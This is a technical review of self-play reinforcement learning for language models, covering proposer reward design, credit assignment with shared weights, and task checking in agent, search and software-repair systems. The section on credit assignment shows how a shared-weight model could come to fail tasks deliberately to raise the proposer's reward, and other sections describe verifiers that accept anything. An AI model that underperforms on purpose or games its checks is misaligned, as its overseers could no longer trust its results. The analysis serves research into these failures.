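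The rewards for individual tasks are also noisy. At the Absolute Zero target, the expected reward for a single task is 0.65 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is larger than the difference between the averages at p = 0.25 and p = 0.5. Any p between about 0.16 and 0.39 gives an average reward of at least 90% of the maximum. A proposer can probably learn to avoid trivial and hopeless tasks from this reward, but it would need many examples to learn to target a precise difficulty. Wei and colleagues call solve-rate feedback weak and noisy, and doubt that a bug-writing model can work out from a single number what made a bug hard.

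### The case for middling difficulty

The main argument for rewarding mixed results is that when every attempt at a question scores the same, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the solver learns nothing from that question. The expected flat reward, 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, is the probability of a mixed result. If training uses the same number of attempts, it is therefore also the probability that a GRPO solver learns anything from the question.

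That justifies avoiding the extremes but only weakly supports aiming for a success rate of one half. With eight attempts, any success rate p from 0.25 to 0.75 gives a mix of successes and failures about 90% of the time or more. Preferring the middle of that range also requires an argument that an even split produces a stronger signal.

How much a task contributes to the solver's update depends on how the system calculates advantages. If it only subtracts the average reward, the squared advantages of eight attempts add up to 8s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. This total is 2 for four successes and 0.875 for one. Liu and colleagues train this way, so their variance reward fits their solver's update. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the total 8 for every mix of successes and failures. By this measure, a flat reward for all mixed results suits GRPO better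 than a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half.

Huang and colleagues, who do use GRPO, justify one half differently. They describe how much the solver could still learn by its KL divergence from an optimal solver. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They cite a result that this divergence is at least

p(1 − p) / (2β²)

where β sets the strength of regularization during training. The bound is largest at p = ½. However, it is only a lower bound, and a hard question with a low bound could still have a large divergence.

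Suppose the optimal solver is the usual one for training with a penalty of strength β on moving away from the current solver. The divergence is then exactly log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, again by arithmetic done here. It peaks close to p = 0.5 only if β is large. The peak is at p = 0.42 when β is 1, and at p = 0.10 when β is 0.1. With weak regularization, the same reasoning would therefore imply that the proposer should set quite hard questions.

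The argument from zero advantages is also weaker for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, because its baselines are not specific to one question. Zhao and colleagues' claim that extreme tasks offer "little to no learning signal" is too strong for their own algorithm. The solver's answers to such a task still provide a signal, but training can't use it to compare a good answer with a bad one.

### Experiments that compare difficulties

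Liu and colleagues compared four of these rewards by training Qwen3-4B-Base with each and keeping the rest of the configuration the same. They measured average accuracy on seven maths and four general-reasoning benchmarks. Like the flat reward, their "threshold" reward gives 1 for a mixed result and 0 otherwise.

| Proposer reward, best first | Overall, as published | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
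| Variance of the solver's scores | 44.9 | 50.6 | 35.0 |
| R-Zero's formula | 43.6 | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| Threshold | 41.4 | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 48.2 | 30.8 |

The two rewards that peak at one half did best, which supports aiming for tasks of medium difficulty rather than the harder ones that 1 − s favors. All four rewards beat the untrained model's 35.8, so the choice of formula contributed less to the improvement than training as a whole.

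The gaps are less certain than they appear in the table, because Liu and colleagues give one score per reward with no measure of spread, and some of the published overall scores don't match the other two columns. Averaging those columns, weighted by their number of benchmarks, gives the published 44.9 for the variance reward, but 44.1, 42.4 and 41.9 for the others. The order stays the same, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 4.2 points to 3.0.

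The bottom-ranked row is also odd because its general reasoning and overall scores match those of the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on Python tasks, in the paper's main comparison. This could be a coincidence, or the row could include results from a different experiment. The variance reward's advantage over R-Zero's formula doesn't depend on that row, but it is only about one point.

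R-Zero provides indirect evidence from the solver's side. Its data filter keeps a question only if three to seven of ten answers match the most common one. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general score from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter may help partly because it selects questions of middling difficulty. But low agreement can also mean that a question is ambiguous or that its majority answer is wrong, so the filter also removes bad labels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

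Wei and colleagues suggest that bugs that are too easy or too hard make training less efficient but don't harm the solver, and they note that real training data also contains a range of difficulties. If they are right, a rough difficulty reward can save computation, but choosing the exact difficulty at which it peaks is unlikely to matter much.

### Equally hard tasks can teach different things

Every formula above gives two programs the same reward if the solver succeeds on them equally often, even if it could learn more from one than the other. Suppose the solver tries to predict the output of each program eight times and is right twice for each. The first program adds up a long list, and the solver knows what to do but makes careless slips. The second uses a Python feature that the solver usually misunderstands. Training on correct answers to the second might teach the solver something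 that helps with many other programs, while training on correct answers to the first may only reinforce the attempts that happened to avoid a slip.

Liu and colleagues criticise the 1 − s reward because it "conflates difficulty with learning value". The objection is sound, but it also applies to their variance reward, which depends only on s too. Moving the peak from a success rate of a quarter to one half changes which difficulty earns the most reward, but two equally difficult tasks still earn the same reward even if one is more useful.

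*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises the same objection to R-Zero's formula, for a model that can use tools to answer questions about images. The solver's answers might split evenly because it needs a tool and uses it badly, or because the question is confusing and no tool would help. Both kinds of question earn the proposer the maximum reward, though only the first gives the solver useful practice with tools.

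A reward based only on the solve rate does not discourage repetition. Ten copies of a question at the right difficulty would all score well, but the solver would learn little more from them than from one. Huang and colleagues therefore group similar questions and subtract each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. For example, in a batch of 128, each question in a group of 32 loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8, a larger drop than from removing the difficulty filter.

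*CompassPlay* provides a more direct test because it kept the Absolute Zero rule about which tasks can earn a reward and replaced only 1 − s with a learning reward. Average maths accuracy was 50.4% (standard deviation 2.9 points) with the learning reward and 47.7% (standard deviation 1.1 points) with 1 − s. Given this spread and only three runs each, the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

Difficulty rewards remain attractive because they require little extra computation. A system that already samples several attempts per task can calculate the solve rate from those attempts. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of eight-answer group to score the proposer and to train the solver. *Learning What to Practice* (September 2026) still used R-Zero's formula, together with the repetition penalty.

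## Which role is credited with which reward when the weights are shared

Under a reward of 1 − s, each additional correct answer from the solver usually lowers the proposer's reward. This is an ordinary conflict between two learners if the roles have separate weights, but if they share weights, the same model receives both rewards and could in principle get more in total by answering some tasks incorrectly. Whether training encourages this depends on which outputs are credited with which reward. The objective that Zhao and colleagues write down would credit the solver's answers with the proposer's reward, but their update does not.

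### The objective on paper

Zhao and colleagues define the aim of training as maximising

J(θ) = E[ r_propose(τ, πθ) + λ · r_solve(y, y\*) ]

where τ is a proposed task, y is the solver's answer, y\* is the correct answer and λ sets how much the solver's reward counts. The average runs over prompts, proposals and answers. The shared weights θ affect this total in several ways. They determine which tasks the model writes and how it answers them, and the answers in turn affect the proposer's reward.

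The following derivation uses the published formulas but is not in the paper. Let p be the probability that the current solver gets task τ right, and R(p) the proposer's expected reward for that task. The objective is then the average of R(p) + λp over proposed tasks. Both the choice of task and the value of p depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

∇J = E[ (R(p) + λp) ∇log π(τ) ] + E[ (R′(p) + λ) ∇p ]

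The first average changes which tasks the model writes. The second changes how it answers them, because ∇p is the direction that makes right answers more likely. R′(p) is the slope of the proposer's reward, or how much that reward rises when the solver becomes slightly more accurate. Multiplying out the brackets gives four separate credits:

| Output that receives credit | Whose reward | Term | In the published update? |
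|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Proposer's | R(p) ∇log π(τ) | Yes |
| Proposal | Solver's | λp ∇log π(τ) | No |
| Answer | Solver's | λ ∇p | Yes, with no explicit λ |
| Answer | Proposer's | R′(p) ∇p | No |

The published update has only two of these because each role's advantages come from that role's own reward. The update treats the proposer's reward as a fixed external number, although the model's own answers produced it. Reinforcement learning with several agents normally works this way, since each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward. Zhao and colleagues train one set of weights as if it were two agents.

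The solver apparently trains on a separate answer rather than the eight attempts that set the proposer's reward, which further separates the two rewards. The answer it trains on cannot change the proposer's reward for the task, so crediting it with that reward would only add noise. To include the missing term, the training code would have to train on the eight attempts themselves.

### Eight right answers would be worth no more than one

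Suppose it did, and followed the written objective exactly. The next table shows the total reward for one task with eight attempts, leaving out the penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. The solver's reward is averaged over the eight attempts.

| Right answers | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.9375 |
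| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights (λ = 1), the total is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does. Its expected value is therefore the probability of at least one success:

[(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ] + p = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a solver that is right half the time on a task, with eight attempts, the total expected reward is 0.996. Raising its accuracy to 90% would increase its own expected reward by 0.4 but the total by only 0.004. At p = 0.5, the slope of the solver's reward is 1 and the slope of the proposer's reward is −0.9375, so the slope of the total is 0.0625. The total would still reinforce right answers, but only a sixteenth as much as the solver's reward alone.

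On very hard tasks, the missing term works in the opposite direction. At p = 0.05, another right answer often makes the difference between no successes and one, so it raises the proposer's reward too. The combined slope is about 5.6, compared with 1 for the solver's own reward. The expected total equals pass@8, the probability of at least one right answer in eight attempts. Training on the written objective with λ = 1 would raise that probability but put little pressure on the model to answer correctly every time. This might help with the weakness that Chae and colleagues found in their reruns, where self-play brought no advantage when the model had many attempts.

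If the solver's reward has less weight than the proposer's, wrong answers can become profitable. With λ = 0.5, the slope at p = 0.5 is −0.4375, so the update would make right answers less likely. The best success rate is

p = 1 − ((1 − λ)/n)^(1/(n−1))

or about 33% for eight attempts. A model that could solve the task every time would earn a total of 0.5 by doing so and an average of 0.79 by succeeding on a third of its attempts. No plan or intention is needed for this, since the update would simply reinforce the wrong answers. Even at λ = 0.99 the best success rate is only 62%, although the advantage over perfect accuracy is then just 0.003.

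These weights apply to the solver's *average* reward, which matters when coding the update. A natural implementation would give every attempt its own reward plus the proposer's full reward. That counts eight solver rewards against one proposer reward, so it corresponds to λ = 8. At p = 0.5, the combined slope would be 7.06, well above zero. Wrong answers would increase the combined reward only if each attempt's own reward had a weight below one eighth. An accidental bug of this kind therefore seems less dangerous than the equal-weights result suggests, although dividing each role's rewards by their own standard deviation would change the weights again.

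Including the other missing term, which credits a proposal with the solver's success, could do more damage. With λ = 1, a proposal would earn 0.91 on average if the solver had a 26% chance of success, 0.996 at 50% and 1 at 100%. The reward would no longer favour challenging tasks, and would slightly favour trivial ones. So, at least when the two rewards have equal weight, Absolute Zero favours harder tasks only because its update doesn't follow the written objective. Zhao and colleagues describe λ as balancing the search for learnable tasks against better problem-solving, but their advantage formula doesn't contain it.

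The problem is most obvious in a fully zero-sum game, such as the minimax game in Language Self-Play. If one role gains exactly what the other loses, the two rewards always add up to the same number, so the gradient of their equally weighted sum is zero. A single model can learn from such a game only if the update keeps the two roles' credit separate.

### Influence without credit

Crediting each role only with its own reward determines which behavior an update reinforces, but because the roles share weights, the update can also change how the other role behaves.

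Suppose the update reinforces a proposal τ, written in response to prompt z, with advantage A and a small step size η. The log-probability of some answer y to a different prompt x then changes by approximately

η A · ∇log π(τ | z) · ∇log π(y | x)

where the last two factors form a dot product, which measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they are well aligned, making the proposal more likely makes the answer more likely too. If they point in opposite directions, the answer becomes less likely. The formula applies equally to right and wrong answers. Practice at writing programs with alternating sums might make the solver better at evaluating them, or it might strengthen a habit that gets in the way. This is *spillover*, and it occurs whether or not it benefits the role that caused it.

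*Opponent shaping* trains a learner to seek out such changes. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues gave each agent an extra gradient term for its effect on the other agent's next learning step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate by reciprocating, while ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other. A proposer trained this way would receive credit for tasks that change the solver to the proposer's benefit. The Absolute Zero update has no such term, so the proposer receives no extra credit when spillover happens to benefit it.

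The rewards also leave out effects on later rounds. A valid Absolute Zero proposal can influence many future tasks as an example in later prompts, but its reward depends only on its own difficulty. Likewise, if wrong answers in one round led to easier tasks in the next, the solver might earn more reward in that next round, but the wrong answers would still get negative advantages.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this kind of situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built a small test in which cooperating lowered an agent's present reward but raised the reward available at the next step. The training objective counted only the present reward, but agents could still learn to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training. This is an outer loop that trains several agents and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with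 copies of the stronger ones.

Self-play would have a similar outer loop if someone ran it many times and kept the runs with the highest proposer reward. That would favour a solver whose mistakes kept the proposer's rewards high, even though no single update credited those mistakes. Choosing runs by accuracy on outside benchmarks would be much safer in this respect, because a model that failed on every kind of task would score poorly. A model that failed only on its own practice tasks could still be chosen.

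### Separate weights in PasoDoble

When the proposer and solver are separate copies of the model, training one does not change the weights of the other. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PasoDoble, a system that trains two such copies. The proposer reads an extract from a collection of mathematical text, then writes a question and its answer. The solver, which does not see the extract, attempts the question six times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the proposer's.

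The proposer's reward is 1.1 − s for difficulty, plus up to 0.2 for a question that differs from recent ones. The whole reward is zero if s is 0.2 or less, or if the question is too similar to recent ones. The solver trains only on questions with s above 0.2, and skips those it gets right every time.

Zhang and colleagues call the objectives "(partially) zero-sum". On an accepted question, the solver's average reward is s and the proposer's difficulty reward is 1.1 − s, so the two add up to 1.1. The lower limit and the reward for variety keep the game as a whole from being zero-sum. With six attempts, one success leaves the proposer with nothing, while a second raises its difficulty reward to 0.77. Both roles gain from the second success, and their interests conflict only after it.

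The credit that Absolute Zero omits would not fit naturally here. The solver's weights affect the proposer's reward, but the solver's objective does not include that reward, so there is no reason to reinforce answers for raising it.

Separate weights don't remove every incentive to fail, however. PasoDoble's written solver objective is the average success rate over accepted questions. Suppose the solver answers one question correctly in two of six attempts and another in five of six, for an average of 58%. If it failed one more attempt at the harder question, the filter would drop that question and the average would rise to 83%. As in Absolute Zero, this incentive is in the objective as written, but an update that scores each answer only for correctness gives no credit for getting a question removed.

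Zhang and colleagues also tried a shared-weights version on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on example responses to teach them the required format, a stage they call the *cold start*. The averages cover six maths benchmarks.

| Setup | After the cold start | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 24.6 | 38.3 | 13.6 |
| Shared weights | 26.7 | 35.1 | 8.4 |

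The shared model started ahead of the two separate copies but finished behind them, with the largest gaps on AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. This is some evidence that the roles interfere with each other inside one small model. But the shared model's cold start mixed examples of both roles, so the two setups differed before self-play began, and two copies also have twice as many weights. One comparison at one model size is too little to show that separate weights are better in general.

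Using separate copies of the model for the proposer and solver makes it easier to see how the proposer helps. When Zhang and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the solver, the average score fell by 1.1 to 4.4 points for all six models they tested. Training the proposer could not have directly changed the solver's weights, so the benefit must have come through the questions and the answers supplied with them.

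Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained proposer on the maths benchmarks. In the version of PasoDoble that trains the two roles in alternating blocks, the Qwen3-1.7B proposer averaged 27.8%, against 26.8% for the original model and 39.6% for the solver, so learning to write questions and answers did little for its ability to solve problems. A proposer trained without the mathematical extracts did slightly better, at 30.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the proposer's deficit to the unfamiliar answer format, so the test may understate what it had learned.

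Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much of the gain depends on accurate credit. They replaced the solver's correctness reward with a coin flip, which also made the proposer's difficulty reward random, and the average score fell to 0.75%. When they repeated this but gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, the score reached 32.2%. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is well below the full method's 38.3%. But it is also 7.6 points above the cold-start score, so a reward with no information about whether an answer was right produced more than half of the full gain.

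This is close to the random-reward test that the Absolute Zero results lack, though it uses a different system and a different Qwen model. It suggests that correct credit helps, but that much of the improvement in such a system can come from learning to answer in the expected form.

### Evidence that one role's practice helps the other

Spillover can be useful, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* presents it as a main reason to share weights. Its system, OPT-Zero, trains a language model to turn written descriptions of planning problems into mathematical models. A typical problem is to work out how many units of two products a factory should make with limited materials and labour. The proposer writes the description, the mathematical model and code that solves it. The solver receives only the description and must write its own mathematical model and code. Gurobi,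 a commercial optimisation program, computes the best achievable value, which serves as the correct answer.

OPT-Zero's proposer reward does not depend on the solver's attempts at the new problem. It is the product of three scores: whether the problem is valid, whether the proposer's code finds the correct value, and how well the problem's structure matches a target. The structure score is based on features such as the number of variables and how many constraints share them. The credit R′(p) is zero within an update because changing the solver's accuracy doesn't change the proposer's reward for that problem.

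The solver still influences later rounds. After each round, OPT-Zero adjusts the next round's target using the typical size of the new problems that the solver got right in more than a quarter and at most three quarters of its attempts. If the solver began to fail on large problems, they would drop out of this group and the target could shrink. The proposer would then get more reward for smaller problems, but the solver's wrong answers would receive no credit for the change.

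The main evidence for transfer comes from training one role at a time, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base. The first average in the table gives six benchmarks equal weight, and the second gives all 1,492 problems equal weight.

| Roles trained | Average over benchmarks | Average over problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.2 | 68.4 |
| Proposer only | 69.1 | 79.8 |
| Solver only | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| Both | 81.6 | 90.3 |

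The proposer-only result is the clearest case of spillover in these experiments. The model improved by 12.9 points at solving problems without any solver updates, so the gain must have come through the shared weights.

It is less clear what transferred, because OPT-Zero's proposer does much of the solver's job. It writes a mathematical model in the same format as the solver and code for the same program, and it can earn at most 0.3 instead of 1 for a valid problem if its code is incorrect. The gain may therefore come mainly from practice at modelling and coding rather than from inventing problems. Removing the proposer's code and the reward for it lowered the average over problems from 90.3% to 87.1%, about half of the 6-point loss from not training the proposer at all.

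The separate gains also overlap. Training only the proposer raises the benchmark average by 12.9 points, and training only the solver raises it by 18.9. If these gains were independent, training both would add 31.8 points, but it adds 25.4. This could be because the two roles practise some of the same skills, although there is also less room to improve as scores approach 100%.

To measure transfer from solver to proposer, the paper tracks how often the proposer's code finds the correct value for its own problem. This rate rose even when only the solver was trained, and rose most when both roles were trained. This is good evidence that solver training improves the proposer's code, but weaker evidence that it improves the proposer's choice of useful problems, which the solver never practises.

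PasoDoble's proposer barely improved at solving problems, while OPT-Zero's improved a lot. The difference probably comes more from the tasks than from whether the weights were shared. PasoDoble's proposer could work out about half of its answers from the extract it had just read, so it needed less reasoning. OPT-Zero's proposer had to write a complete, working solution every time.

These results also affect how to interpret experiments that leave the proposer untrained. When PasoDoble freezes the proposer, its weights stay the same throughout. The solver-only versions of OPT-Zero and Absolute Zero withhold the proposer's reward, but the solver's updates still change the weights used to write the tasks. The 1.4 points that Absolute Zero's model lost in the solver-only version therefore measure the value of *rewarding* the proposer, and a proposer with fixed weights might have done worse. In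 OPT-Zero, the 6.5 points gained by adding proposer training could come from better problems, extra practice through the shared weights, or both.

### How deliberate failure would show up

A high failure rate would not by itself show that a solver had learned to fail for the proposer's benefit. OPT-Zero's solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the valid problems its proposer wrote, even though the same model had produced a working mathematical formulation of each one and the proposer's prompt asks for a task that is "challenging but solvable for yourself". But the solver sees only the story, which may leave out a detail in the formulation, and the proposer received no reward for those failures.

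In PasoDoble, many of the solver's apparent failures are probably the proposer's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check samples of the proposer's questions. The proposer's answer agreed with GPT-5 mini's 31% of the time when the solver's success rate was 0.2 or lower, and 73% of the time when it was above 0.2 but below 1. On the questions that looked hardest, a solver that gave the right answer would often have been marked wrong.

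A direct test would need tasks with answers known to be correct, and it would have to separate lost ability from withheld answers. It could use a fixed set of the model's own practice tasks and train on all eight attempts at each, once with the proposer's reward added to their credit and once without. By the arithmetic above, with λ = 0.5, the success rate on tasks the model can already solve should fall towards 33% and stop there when the reward is added, but keep rising when it is not. If the model trained with the added reward still solved the same problems in an ordinary benchmark prompt, the failures would be specific to self-play, whereas if its accuracy fell there too, the update would have damaged the skill itself.

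## Agents that write tasks with tools

Each Absolute Zero task is a short program, so a Python interpreter can compute the correct answer. An interpreter can't do this for a customer's request to cancel one order and exchange an item in another. That request requires an *agent*, a language model that uses tools over several turns and reads each result before its next step. The agent has to look up the customer, find the orders and change a database, and its success depends on the database's final state.

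For tasks like this, the proposer has to write more, including a goal that can be reached from the environment's starting state and a test that checks the final state. It also has to use the tools itself to find out what the environment contains. Its test can reject good work or accept bad work, and the solve rate can't be used to distinguish these errors from real difficulty or real skill. Much of the design of these systems is therefore devoted to checking a task before the solver trains on it.

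### A task that comes with its own test

The Self-Challenging Agents that Zhou and colleagues introduced in June 2025 work in four environments: a set of calculation tools, a collection of artificial web pages, and the customer-service systems of a shop and an airline. The proposer, which they call the challenger, explores one of these with its tools and then writes a task in four parts. The prompt for the shop contains a worked example:

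- The *instruction* describes a customer who wants to exchange a water bottle for a glass one and cancel another order.
- The *verification function* is Python code that looks up both orders and checks the new item, the payment method and the cancellation.
- The *example solution* lists tool calls that should make the changes.
- The *failure cases* are near misses that the function should reject, such as an exchange for the wrong bottle.

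An automatic checker runs all the code on a freshly reset database. If the verification function rejects the example solution or accepts a failure case, the checker returns the error message and the challenger can revise its task.

Few of the challenger's tasks passed every check. When it wrote only an instruction and a verification function, 47.7% of the functions ran as valid Python. When it also had to supply a working solution, 9.5% of its tasks passed, and when it had to add failure cases too, 5.2% passed.

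To see what each part contributes, one of the researchers read 50 attempts at shop tasks from each version and judged whether the reward was correct. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it also made false successes more common through a selection effect. For example, if 5 of 100 verification functions accept anything, and only one in ten of the other 95 tasks comes with a working solution, the filter passes all 5 faulty tasks and 9 or 10 sound ones. The faulty share then rises from 5% to about a third.

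The failure cases catch these functions, because a function that accepts anything also accepts the failures. With the failure cases in place, the researcher found no false successes in a sample of 50. This is a clear improvement, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Solvers still often failed because of flaws in the tasks. For example, an instruction might ask the solver to return one of a customer's latest orders without specifying which one. The example solution still passes because it returns the order the challenger chose, so running the code doesn't reveal that the instruction leaves out this information.

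### Training on 800 invented tasks

The challenger is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B whose weights stay fixed. The solver, which Zhou and colleagues call the executor, starts from the same model and makes 12,000 attempts at 800 tasks, an average of 15 per task.

The main results come from *rejection fine-tuning*, which discards the failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. This amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, since attempts with a reward of 0 add nothing to the gradient. The model goes through one cycle of writing tasks, attempting them and training, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner repeats the cycle hundreds of times.

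The table gives success rates on tasks from existing benchmarks, averaged over four trials. The last column is for Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier method in which the same model invents instructions without exploring first and then judges its own attempts.

| Environment | Llama-3.1-8B | After self-challenging | After PAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 44.9 | 14.0 |
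| Shop | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.0 | 23.5 | 12.9 |

PAE helped with calculation, where the tool documentation describes almost everything the agent needs, and helped little or not at all elsewhere. Self-challenging adds both exploration and executable tests, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

The average almost doubled, but web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the total gain. Much of what the model learned was also specific to one environment. Zhou and colleagues' examples include formatting the arguments for a hotel-booking tool correctly and asking for a customer's email address and postcode before opening an account. A single model trained on the tasks from all four environments averaged 23.0%, slightly below the separate models. The agents seem to have learned each environment's procedures more than any general skill with tools.

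The variety of tasks also mattered. In the calculation environment, more attempts at the same tasks always raised success on those tasks. But with only 200 tasks, success on the benchmark fell slightly as attempts increased, and it rose steadily only with 800. The training method made a large difference. Algorithms that update the model while it is still making attempts, such as PPO and GRPO, reached 43.2% success in this environment, although a poorly tuned GRPO run dropped to 0% near the end.

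Better tasks would help further. Zhou and colleagues built another 800 calculation tasks from examples they wrote by hand and checked their quality, and training on them gave better results. But producing sound tasks automatically already takes a lot of computation. For the shop, writing the tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 24 hours for the attempts and 3 for the fine-tuning.

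### A question that must be easy with the right documents

In web search, checking the solver's answer is simple because a judge only has to compare it with a known one. The hard part is making sure that the question leads to that answer. In Search Self-Play (Lu et al., October 2025), the proposer starts from the answer and works backwards to a question. The answers come from a list of 50,000 taken from public question-answering datasets.

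In one example, the answer is Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. The proposer searches and finds that Edwin Lutyens designed it and also created the garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll. It then writes a question asking for the name of the 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who made that garden with Jekyll. The solver has to identify Lutyens first and then look for his castle.

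Simple rules first remove questions that are very short, contain their own answer or were written without a search. A model then takes the solvability test described earlier, in which it has to answer from the proposer's documents without searching. If the model answers correctly, the solver attempts the question five times with a search engine, and the proposer earns 1 − s.

Success in the reading test therefore helps the proposer, while success in the search contest costs it reward. Let c be the probability that a question passes the checks, and p the probability that the solver then finds the answer by searching. By arithmetic from the published rules, the proposer's expected reward is

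c(1 − p)

The expected reward is almost zero for a question with no answer, where c is near 0, and for one that anybody could answer, where p is near 1. A question like the one about Castle Drogo might have c = 0.9 and p = 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.54. The reward is highest for questions that are easy with the right documents and hard without them, and such questions make good search exercises.

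Lu and colleagues first wrote the cooperative part as a second training objective, in which both roles would learn to raise accuracy on the reading test. Training on both objectives at once proved inefficient, so they turned this one into a filter. The solver gets no reward for passing the reading test, and the proposer only loses its chance of a reward when the test fails. By default, the reader is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is separate from the solver and much larger than most of the models that Lu and colleagues train. Using a separate model makes the check stronger but the system less self-contained than its name suggests.

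The reading test has a loophole. A proposer that has collected five biographies could ask who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five documents but practically impossible to answer by searching the whole web. To discourage such questions, Lu and colleagues add unrelated documents from other questions to the test. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training with different versions of the test.

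| Reading test | Simpler questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Some form of reading test clearly helps on the simpler questions. On multi-step questions the scores vary without much pattern, and the advantage of four documents may be partly luck. Lu and colleagues chose four because it did best on the same benchmarks they use for their main results, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

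### Why a small penalty stopped the proposer

The proposer receives zero reward for a question that fails the checks. The published update subtracts no baseline from the reward, so a failed question leaves the weights unchanged. Over training, the share of questions that passed rose from almost none to about half.

When Lu and colleagues penalised the proposer 0.1 for each failure, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. Early on, nearly every question fails, so nearly every update makes the model's latest output less likely without making any particular alternative more likely. The proposer's writing became more random, which produced more failures and more penalties. With few new questions arriving, the solver practised on the same old ones. Its reward therefore kept rising, which made training appear to be going well.

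When a batch has too few valid questions, the training code fills it with earlier ones from a store. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 48.7 when the code emptied this store every ten steps, and 44.4 when it kept every question.

Self-play raised that base model's average over seven benchmarks from 22.3 to 48.7, and the instruction-tuned version's from 41.5 to 49.5. Models that were already good at searching gained less. Search-R1-7B, which had trained on human-written questions, rose from 53.9 to 55.7, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 55.1 to 58.5. Part of the base model's large gain probably comes from learning to call the search tool and answer in the expected format, which an instruction-tuned model does better from the start.

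### Dr. Zero does without the list of answers

Search Self-Play still depends on people for its 50,000 answers. Dr. Zero, from January 2026, removes that dependence by having the proposer choose the answer as well as the question. Yue and colleagues set how many *hops*, or linked facts, each question should require, with one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions in a 4:3:2:1 ratio. The proposer has to support its answer with retrieved passages, but no separate model is tested on whether it can answer the question from those passages, so a wrong answer can go undetected if the solver sometimes makes the same mistake.

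The proposer and solver are two copies of the model that train in turns. If the solver gets k of n attempts right, the proposer's difficulty reward is (n − k)/(n − 1), or zero if k is 0 or n. With five attempts, the reward is 1 for one correct answer and 0.25 for four. Unlike the rule in Search Self-Play, this rule gives no reward for a question the solver never answers correctly, which partly makes up for the lack of a reading test.

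With a 3B model, Dr. Zero answered 32.6% of benchmark questions correctly, practically the same as the 32.7% of Search-R1, which trained on human-written questions. Dr. Zero scored higher on all three one-hop benchmarks and lower on all four multi-hop ones. With a 7B model, it scored 37.2% after the second round of training, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. A third round lowered Dr. Zero's score to 36.0%.

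These scores are not comparable with those of Search Self-Play because Yue and colleagues count an answer only if it matches the reference text exactly, while Lu and colleagues have a language model judge whether the meaning is the same. The supervised 7B Search-R1 model scores 38.4 in one paper and 53.9 in the other, and at least part of the gap must come from the scoring.

### Planting a bug in real software

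Self-play SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues from Meta and two American universities presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies the loop to software repair. Each task begins with a *container*, a sealed copy of a real software project with everything it needs to run. One model, with shared weights, plays both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it gets a command line and a file editor, but no information about how to run the project's tests or which language the project uses.

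Suppose the project is a library that reads dates and times. The proposer looks around, finds the tests for time zones and works out how to run them. It deletes the time-zone code from two files and repairs an import so that the library still starts. Then it deletes the tests that would reveal the damage, as if the bug had slipped past the project's developers. It submits five files:

- a patch that introduces the bug;
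- a second patch that removes or weakens the tests;
- a list of the test files that count;
- a script that runs the tests;
- a small program that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test.

The prompts specify either deleting large amounts of code or reverting old changes from the project's history, because a plain request for a bug tended to produce trivial one-line edits. The training code runs several checks on the result before the solver sees it.

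| What the training code checks | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Test files | All of them exist in the original project, and they include every file that the second patch changes |
| Output program | It produces a result for each test |
| Original code | More than a minimum number of tests pass |
| Size of the bug | The first patch changes at least a minimum number of code files |
| Effect of the bug | At least a minimum number of passing tests now fail |
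| Hidden bug | Some of the failing tests pass once the second patch is in place |
| Need for each file | Restoring any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass |

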